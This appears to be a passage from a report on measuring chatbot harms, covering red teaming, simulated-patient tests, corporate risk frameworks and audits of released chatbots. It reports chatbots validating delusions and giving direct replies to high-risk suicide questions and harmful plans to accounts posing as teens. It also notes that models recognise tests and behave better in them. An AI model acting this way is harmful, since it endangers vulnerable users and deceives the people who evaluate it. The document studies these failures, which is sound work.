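| Ganguli and colleagues | 1,000 attacks by crowdworkers | Three reviewers and the original tester | 0.32 on a five-point scale; 0.55 among reviewers on a yes-or-no scale |
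| Draelos and colleagues | 888 medical answers | One physician per question | Not measurable |
| *VERA-MH Concept Paper* | An early set of simulated conversations | 15 clinicians | 36% to 48%, depending on the criterion |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 simulated conversations | Three clinicians per conversation | 0.77 |
| Bentley and colleagues | The same 90 conversations | An AI judge against the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 |

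The later clinicians trained together and used a detailed form with 30 items, which probably helped them agree. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. Agreement also does not prove that the judges are right. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that there are no universal guidelines yet on what a chatbot must do when a user may be suicidal, and they warn against treating the test as a comprehensive certification.

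Twenty turns is still short compared with the Belgian man's six weeks with Eliza. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) argue that human role-play cannot solve this problem, because the tester is not a patient. A bad conversation does not make the tester more hopeless the following week. They built 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems. Each patient model keeps scores for states such as hopelessness and updates them after every reply. Between sessions, it writes a journal about the week, during which the simulated patient may relapse or attempt suicide.

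In one study, researchers ran 369 sessions with six AI therapists, including one they had instructed to be harmful as a check on the method. AI therapists validated patients' delusions and failed to calm suicidal crises. The sessions are useful evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but the effects on patients are much less certain because a language model only predicted how a person would react.

Nine clinicians and students rated the simulated patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5 on average, though one compared some of the dialogue to "a dramatic Disney movie". In a second check, the researchers told each patient model how hopeless it was and then had it fill in a questionnaire about hopelessness. The answers closely matched the assigned levels, but this is weaker evidence of realism because it shows mainly that the models kept to their roles. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study also gave mixed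 ratings for realism.

Other researchers write gradual decline into their test conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 12-turn conversations that move from loneliness to delusion and then to a plan to act on it. Each has one version in which the user states the delusion openly and another in which the chatbot has to infer it. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) starts from 18 documented cases of harm, including suicide, psychosis and anorexia. It varies the user's age, gender and social position to create 2,160 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one with four models. These methods test gradual decline, which a single shocking prompt cannot reproduce, but a few dozen messages written in one go do not reproduce attachment that develops over months.

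### Languages other than English

A safeguard that works in English may fail in other languages. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has run two public exercises on this problem. In late 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages. In the next exercise, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications would leak data.

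GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the tested applications' weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English. A red team with mostly Western ties, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, could easily miss these weaknesses. A company whose red team finds no problems in English therefore has little basis for reassuring people who use its chatbot in another language.

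### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and find no failures. If each conversation has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly take as the upper bound the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

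If testers find no failures in 10,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be zero, but the result is also consistent with up to 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. To lower that figure to 100 failures, the testers would need about 3 million conversations without a failure.

Even this assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use, that the judge notices every failure, and that the chatbot behaves the same in tests as with users. The next table uses invented figures for each problem to show how the result changes when one of these assumptions fails.

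| Problem with the 10,000 clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| The judge misses half of all failures | 0.06% | 60,000 |
| The model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in them | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Fifty testers write 200 similar prompts each | 0.6% | About 630,000 |

The last row uses a standard correction for grouped data, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 between the results of prompts written by the same tester. At that correlation, 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 480 independent ones.

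Real red teaming exercises have produced repetitive tests. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks in Ganguli and colleagues' dataset, and some used templates to write many near-identical prompts because they earned more by finishing tasks quickly. DeepMind's question-writing model repeated one word across many of its questions. The 2,160 scenarios in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* are all based on 18 cases, so they could all miss a kind of harm that those cases don't include.

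Red-team prompts are also unrepresentative. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 involves suicidal thoughts. A representative sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten such conversations. Even if the chatbot handled all ten well, its true failure rate in such conversations could be as high as 26%. Testers are right to concentrate on dangerous conversations, but the overall failure rate in their sample then doesn't describe ordinary use.

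Red teaming can overstate or understate the harm that users experience. Someone who deliberately attacks a chatbot will get more harmful replies than most users do, so the 40% rate that DeepMind's trained attacker achieved is not an estimate of what users would experience. But a lonely person who chats every evening may be harmed without ever writing anything that looks like an attack, and a team of attackers could miss that harm entirely. Perez and colleagues write that if no test case causes harm, this is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases", meaning for questions like the ones they asked.

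The third row of the table draws on the *International AI Safety Report*, which says that models increasingly recognise tests. More tests of the same kind will not solve this problem. It gives researchers another reason to make simulated patients realistic, since a patient whose dialogue sounds like a film script may represent human distress poorly and may also reveal that the conversation is a test.

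A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. A single reply that encourages self-harm proves that the chatbot can produce such a reply, however unusual the prompt was. The company still has to work out how often users would encounter one.

### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues argued that red teaming verges on security theatre when companies or officials present it as an answer to every risk. Security theatre is a display of protection that reassures people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues did not reject red teaming itself, but objected that the term covered so many different activities that outsiders learned very little from the statement "we red-teamed the model".

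The evidence came from six exercises, including the tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three cases, and none disclosed the full cost. Companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the fixes had worked.

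The missing information about repairs is a stronger objection than the fact that no company cancelled a release. DEF CON participants tested models that were already on the market, and a company that repairs a serious fault may have no reason to cancel. Without information about repairs, however, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that fixed its faults from one that only recorded them. Feffer and colleagues relied on public reports and acknowledge that companies may do more in private, but regulators and customers who can see only the reports cannot tell whether companies do.

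The best defence of red teaming is that in each of the same six cases, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of attacks into 20 categories drawn partly from existing lists of harms, and "Other" was a common choice. Bad medical advice is also hard to cover with a list. Draelos and colleagues point out that a leading health benchmark penalises an unsafe statement only if clinicians listed it beforehand, although there are practically limitless ways to give bad advice. A physician reading the whole answer can object to something that nobody listed.

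Open-ended testing can also miss types of attack. Anthropic's staff informally found some that appear nowhere among the 38,961 attempts in the public dataset. Critics are therefore largely right about how companies report red teaming, though its defenders are right about what testers can discover. Companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing which harms they tested for and which they left out, what they asked testers to do, and what happened when they retested, while withholding details that would help an attacker.

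### What managers and users learn

Testers can find a dangerous fault and still have no say in what the company does about it. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company's internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while outsiders who would recommend it usually cannot enforce it. For example, some testers' doubts did not bind OpenAI's managers, who released a GPT-4o update in 2025 anyway. A team of insiders and outsiders would help only if the company also had to disclose the team's recommendations and explain why it had not followed them. Where the law requires testing, a regulator could ask for that explanation.

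Independence also depends on access. DeepMind and Anthropic staff led the two 2022 studies, testing their own companies' models, and Cohere and Google employees helped write the DEF CON report, though its authors say they worked independently. For the 2026 study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models out. Researchers who test closed models only with permission can end up testing the most cooperative companies' products, which may not be the ones that most need testing.

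Any of these findings is hard to trace to a warning that users saw. The closest case is GPT-4, whose system card covered some of the same problems as ChatGPT's opening screen, but nothing shows that a particular test result led to the screen's wording. Companies have reasons to keep findings private. Ganguli and colleagues note that findings may embarrass the company or reveal sensitive details about its system. A precise description of a weakness can also help people exploit it.

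Those reasons do not apply to every finding. Red teams learn where a chatbot tends to fail, and specific information of this kind helped people in the experiments on users. Draelos and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a parent how to manage a child's fever but leaves out that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. A company that found this fault should repair it first. Until the repair works reliably, the company could put the missing warning above every answer about a child's fever, since parents can act on it and it is of no use to an attacker.

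## Scoring studies: whether companies follow risk management frameworks

A warning about children's fevers helps parents only if somebody at the company is responsible for writing, checking and updating it. Risk management frameworks assign these jobs. Researchers have scored companies on the frameworks and promises they publish, and most did poorly. But a company can earn many of the points with documents alone, so the scores are weak evidence about whether its users are safer.

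### One harm through NIST's four functions

The best-known general template is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is voluntary and applies to any industry or use of AI. NIST divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The example below, with invented figures, shows how the maker of a companion chatbot might use them to deal with the risk that the chatbot encourages self-harm.

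Governing means building the rules and habits that the organisation applies to every risk. Before testing starts, the board gives one executive the power to stop a release. It also bars the release of any chatbot that encourages self-harm in more than 2 of every 1,000 simulated crises. Governing continues throughout, while the other three functions apply to a particular system at particular stages.

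Mapping means describing the setting and what could go wrong in it. The team notes that many users will be lonely, that some will be teenagers despite the age limit, that conversations can continue for months, and that another company owns the underlying model and may change it. It also notes that agreeing with a hopeless person every evening may do as much harm as one shocking reply.

To measure the risk, testers run 1,000 short simulated crises and 1,000 long ones. The chatbot encourages self-harm in one of the short conversations and 29 of the long ones. The overall rate of 1.5% obscures this difference. The testers would have missed nearly all the failures if nobody had mapped how long people talk.

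Managing means ranking the risks and acting on them. The executive stops the release. Engineers make the chatbot pass long crisis conversations to a human counsellor. New tests then find two failures in 1,000 long conversations, which is just within the limit. The company records this residual risk, names the person who accepted it, and gives users and families a way to report incidents. After a real incident, the team should revisit its map, because the incident may involve a kind of user nobody had considered.

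NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. A competitor could go through the same four functions with a limit of 50 failures in 1,000 and release its chatbot without fixing it. Both companies could truthfully say they follow the framework.

### Profiles, a certifiable standard and a revision

In July 2024 NIST added a supplement for generative AI, called a profile. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unofficial summary, lists the twelve risks the profile covers. Three of them match the harms in the 2023 cases: "confabulation" (NIST's word for hallucination), data privacy, which covers leaks of personal information, and "human-AI configuration", which includes overreliance and emotional attachment. A company that used the profile would therefore have to consider everyday harms as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

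ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage AI. An unofficial guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists it as "the certifiable complement" to NIST's framework, meaning that an outside body can certify that a company meets it. A certificate is evidence that the company has a system for managing risk, but it doesn't show whether a particular chatbot responds well to a suicidal user.

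Newman, who wrote the 2023 article on warnings with Cleaveland, also co-wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which adapts NIST's framework and another ISO standard for developers of general-purpose models. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes this version, 1.1, as the first annual update. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that Newman and five colleagues published a separate profile in February 2026 for AI agents, which act with little supervision.

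The Berkeley team argued in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Tech Policy Press) that voluntary guidance is not enough, and that governments should make such standards mandatory for developers and give regulators enough authority and resources to enforce them.

NIST is now revising its framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment, renamed the "SI Risk Management Framework". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI in general. The draft keeps the four functions. Removing references to misinformation need not affect work on hallucination, because a chatbot can invent a court case without anyone trying to mislead the public. The instruction on diversity and equity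 could matter more, because some companies may take it as permission to stop measuring whether their chatbots treat social groups differently.

### How frontier safety frameworks differ

NIST wrote its template for everyone, whereas AI developers write frontier safety frameworks for themselves and limit them to severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete framework would contain. The company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. For example, if a model can help a novice through most of the steps towards a biological weapon, the safeguards must block 99.9% of such requests in testing. If the company cannot meet that standard, it pauses development or release until it can.

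The companion company's limit of 2 failures in 1,000 is a threshold of the same kind, so the method can also be applied to self-harm. Developers have mostly applied it to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called this focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Another pointed out that psychosis and suicide are among the largest risks to have materialised so far, partly because models are too sycophantic.

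Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Sixteen companies signed commitments on frontier safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among them, but neither had published a framework by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence.

### The White House promises of 2023

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, reward outsiders who report faults, publish the models' limitations and study risks to society. The White House attached no penalties and created no way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

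In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently, and the whole group then settled their disagreements. The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

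The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of their 480 judgments, but just over half the final answers were "yes", and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was roughly 0.51, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians who rated simulated suicidal conversations. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vaguely worded promises. Scorers can't easily decide whether a company has kept a commitment to "protecting children" when nobody has defined what that involves.

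Some points were also very easy to earn. Companies that make no audio or images received full marks for watermarking. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average score falls to about 47%. Every company earned the point for reporting its model's capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed all the kinds of risk named in the commitments.

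None of the 16 companies earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology and its limitations. OpenAI, which scored highest, also missed the points for reporting its flagship model's limitations and suitable uses. These three promises are the closest to what Cleaveland and Newman wanted from companies.

Several companies had published their own accounts of how they kept the promises, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of them. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but didn't specify that they covered its AI systems. Nobody had to resolve these disagreements, because no penalty depended on them.

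The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, so the gap is not clear evidence that the promises worked. Researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed to find out whether its promise changed anything.

### Ratings of frontier safety frameworks

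At SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

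| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The governance scores are the hardest to excuse. Low scores for risk analysis may partly reflect immature science, since nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that an AI system escapes human control. Appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no new science, yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

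Many of the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate".

Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed, for example through open-ended red teaming.

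A score of 18% reflects whether commitments were present, not how good they were or how safe the company is. Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not match what companies do, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. They also accept that low scores may be natural for a young industry that they are comparing with much older ones.

### The AI Safety Index

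The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates companies more broadly in an index it publishes twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using public material and survey answers from five of them. The index has 37 indicators in six domains. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, and the overall grade is the average across the domains.

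Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Study | What it covers | Criteria | Scorers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' promises to the White House | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Two of the researchers, then group discussion | 13.3% to 83.3% |
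| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frontier safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | Researchers at SaferAI | 8% to 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety practices | 37 indicators | Seven outside experts | 0.33 (F) to 2.66 (C+), where an A is 4.0 |

The index's reviewers gave their own grades, but they used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, so the index does not independently confirm SaferAI's ratings.

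The domain called "current harms" comes closest to what ordinary users experience. Four of its nine indicators are safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The others cover privacy, watermarking, military use, protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the company's record on serious incidents, which the institute added in this edition. If reviewers weighted the nine indicators equally, the incident record would make up less than 2% of a company's overall grade. They seem to have given it more weight, since incidents lowered the grades of companies that did well on the benchmarks.

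The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the domain probably understates harm, because self-harm, wrongful deaths and psychosis associated with AI are hard to count and to attribute to a company. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a numerical score, but the omission makes the index least informative about the harms that have prompted most of the recent chatbot legislation.

Mistral objected to its grade, arguing that the institute's approach penalises developers who let customers download and adapt their models, because those customers choose the safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The argument has some merit for safeguards that customers can add or remove, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. A company can release a model openly and still describe how it decides whether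 the model is safe to release.

The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) quotes other companies' responses to the previous edition. OpenAI said it shares its frameworks and "rigorously" tests its models, and Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models advance. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently in an automated message. None of these statements addresses a particular grade.

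Axios adds that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. These views probably influenced the choice of indicators. A company can gain credit by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe, or by completing the institute's own survey, though neither makes a chatbot less likely to mislead a user.

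### When companies rewrite their own rules

According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

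The argument for such conditions is that if one company stops and a less careful rival continues, the world may be just as exposed to a catastrophe, and the careful company will have lost its influence. But if every company may relax its rules because another has done so, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. The argument is also much weaker for everyday harms. A company that fixes its companion chatbot protects its own users whatever its rivals do, although some users may leave for a less restrictive product.

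Companies need to revise their frameworks as they learn more, so Stelling and colleagues object mainly to revisions made without a record of what changed and why. An outsider comparing two versions often can't tell whether the company found a better method or dropped a promise that was expensive to keep.

### Scores, safety and actual harm

All three sets of ratings depend mainly on what companies disclose. A company that publishes a long framework but hardly tests its chatbot would score higher in all three than one that tests carefully and publishes nothing. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

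The ratings may omit the companies that most need attention. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the institute scored Chai, whose app hosted Eliza, or Character.AI, which runs one of the best-known companion services. More organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this work is not keeping pace with AI deployment.

No published study appears to test whether adopting any of these frameworks reduces harm to chatbot users. Wang and colleagues note that little evidence exists on the strengths and weaknesses of voluntary or mandatory approaches to AI. Comparing companies with and without frameworks would not settle the question, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt one. Researchers would have to follow the same products before and after adoption, count incidents the same way throughout, and compare the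 counts with those for similar products whose makers changed nothing.

The ratings might improve companies' behaviour by embarrassing them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He also pointed out that more than half the companies answered the latest survey, whereas few had shown interest at first. The grades don't yet show an overall improvement. Of the eight companies in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, one got a better grade, three got the same grade and four got a worse one. The institute added two indicators and a panel member between the editions, so some grades may have changed for reasons unrelated to the companies' behaviour.

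### Why the records still matter

A framework can be useful even if its first version changes nothing, because other people can hold the company to it. Four companies weakened their pause commitments, and outsiders noticed only because the companies had published the earlier versions. An auditor can compare a written limit with test results. A family's lawyer can ask why the company released a chatbot that failed its own test. A business choosing a model can see which risks the developer considered and which it left to its customers.

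Wang and colleagues point to Anthropic's page listing each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Readers can check these claims one at a time, though the page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments.

All this works only if the record is precise. California's SB 53 penalises a company for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is unclear. The law may also encourage vagueness, because a company that promises to "consider" pausing, rather than to pause at a stated threshold, can hardly ever break its promise. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring measurable limits, since otherwise the company with the most specific framework takes the greatest legal risk.

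Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable. That seems right for most of the 12, though an internal tool that requires an executive to set a limit before a launch could still prevent harm.

### Whether companies must explain the risks to users

NIST's framework and the Berkeley profile are voluntary, so neither can require a company to explain anything to its users. The White House commitments came closer to doing so, because the companies promised to report their models' limitations and to support public understanding. But the companies could publish the limitations in a technical document that few users would read, and no company earned the point for public understanding.

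None of the 30 indicators used by Wang and colleagues, or of the 37 in the index, tests whether users understood an explanation or acted on it. Ten of the index's indicators cover information sharing, including the hidden instructions companies give their chatbots and the reports they make to governments. A company could earn full marks on all ten while showing its users only the message "AI can make mistakes".

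Such a test would fit easily into NIST's four functions. A company that warns lawyers about invented citations could measure how many lawyers look up a false citation with and without the warning. It could decide beforehand how large an improvement it needs and rewrite the warning if the improvement falls short. A rating organisation could also score the result, which comes from users' behaviour rather than the company's description of itself.

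## Measurements of deployed chatbots: whether harms are falling

Outsiders can question a company's released chatbot and score the replies instead of relying on what the company writes about itself. Several groups have now repeated such tests. News answers seem to have improved, replies to questions about suicide have become safer and then riskier across successive models, and medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared. These tests measure what chatbots write, so they are only indirect evidence of how many people chatbots hurt.

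### How outsiders test a released chatbot

Researchers usually put a fixed set of questions to each chatbot repeatedly, because its answers vary, and score the replies against written criteria. Some testers pose as a particular kind of user. In *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026) put 25 prompts about alcohol misuse, based on a fictional case, to seven chatbots over seven days.

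The measured rate of problems can depend more on which questions are asked than on which chatbot answers them. In one study of chatbots' answers to questions about the news, journalists found significant problems, not counting faulty sources, in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

Results also depend on when a chatbot is tested. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers to the 22 questions it scored by hand were reliable, but some models gave outdated figures or changed their answers over time.

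Testers also have to choose whether to reach the model through the public app, as ordinary users do, or through the application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build products on the model. The model's developer can add hidden instructions and filters to its own app that don't apply to the API.

### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest of the news studies, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists scored 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Faulty sourcing affected 31% and inaccuracy 20%. Some chatbots still named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also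 gave the date he died.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU could compare the answers that BBC journalists scored in each round. The share with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The share with inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of this size. The first round used paid or business versions of three of the four products and the second used free ones, which probably made the improvement look smaller than it was. The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also told the chatbots to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

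Results look better in later tests, but those tests are not repeats of this one. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a two-week audit in February 2026 that tested six chatbots on 150 new questions a day. Many scored above 90%, but the questions were multiple-choice, which is easier than composing an answer with sources. Accuracy was lower in Hindi and dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise.

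In August 2026 the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested whether chatbots repeat foreign propaganda. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. This comparison is useful because many people would otherwise have used a search engine. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

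### How often models guess

Chatbots also refuse fewer questions than before. They refused 3% of questions in the BBC's first round and 0.5% in the larger study. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots did not answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 but answered all of them a year later. NewsGuard blamed this change for an increase in false answers about the news.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a guessing rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

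The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, whether it guessed or declined. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of those questions, which does not mean that 59% of all its answers were false.

| Result on 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong | 59 | 55 |
| Declined | 41 | 445 |
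| Guessing rate | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 5.9% | 5.5% |

Model A guesses far more often than Model B when it doesn't know the answer, but it gives almost the same number of wrong answers because it knows much more. Users would notice the guessing mainly on hard questions. A lawyer looking for a precedent that doesn't exist, for example, would be better off with Model B. The published figures compare different models within a few weeks, so they don't show whether guessing is becoming rarer.

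### Replies to questions about suicide

A team led by RAND, a policy research organisation, wrote 30 questions about suicide, and clinicians rated how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that in the first test, in October 2024, the team asked three models each question 100 times through APIs. None of the models directly answered a very-high-risk question, but OpenAI's model directly answered high-risk ones 78% of the time. It also tended not to answer some harmless requests, including one for online help for someone with suicidal thoughts. A direct answer can therefore be dangerous or helpful, depending on the question.

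Journalists soon got different results from other versions of the chatbots. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports that both could give relevant information in reply to at least one very-high-risk question.

The RAND team repeated its test in March 2026 with five newer models, using both application programming interfaces and consumer apps. It collected 30,000 replies (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*). A language model classified the replies, and its classifications matched those of human coders for 96.3% of a sample of 300.

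| Questions | Direct replies through the API | Direct replies in the public app |
|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |

The models from the three companies in the first test had not become uniformly safer. On very-high-risk questions through the API, direct replies rose from zero to 0.2% for OpenAI's model, 16% for Google's and 48% for Anthropic's. Anthropic's public app gave no direct replies to these questions. Much of the protection seems to come from what a company adds to its own app, so a small company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model would have to add its own. Gemini was an exception, giving slightly more direct replies in the app than through the API.

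In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to three OpenAI models released between the two RAND tests. Together, the three studies give an unusually long series of results for one company's models, all tested through the API.

| OpenAI model | Direct replies, high-risk questions | Direct replies, very-high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 0% |
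| GPT-5 | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 61% | 0.2% |

The results show no steady trend. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5. A single question can also change the averages a lot, because only five questions are rated high risk and six very high risk. One question, asked 100 times, produced almost all of GPT-5.1's 14%.

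These questions are also blunter than much of what distressed people write. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role-played conversations of 10 to 15 turns each. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, also found that chatbots judged very low and very high risk adequately but made systematic errors in between.

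### Tests with teenage accounts

The best-known test of what chatbots tell teenagers is *Fake friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds with problems involving mental health, eating or drugs, and used 20 set prompts with each. ChatGPT did not verify their ages. The group then ran the prompts repeatedly and classed 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful. Education Week (2025) reports that 47% of those harmful replies led to a follow-up message encouraging further harmful behaviour.

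According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), ChatGPT typically warned users posing as teenagers against risky activity, then gave them detailed plans for it. A study that counted only warnings would have scored many of these replies as safe. In response, OpenAI said it was still working to improve the chatbot, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*.

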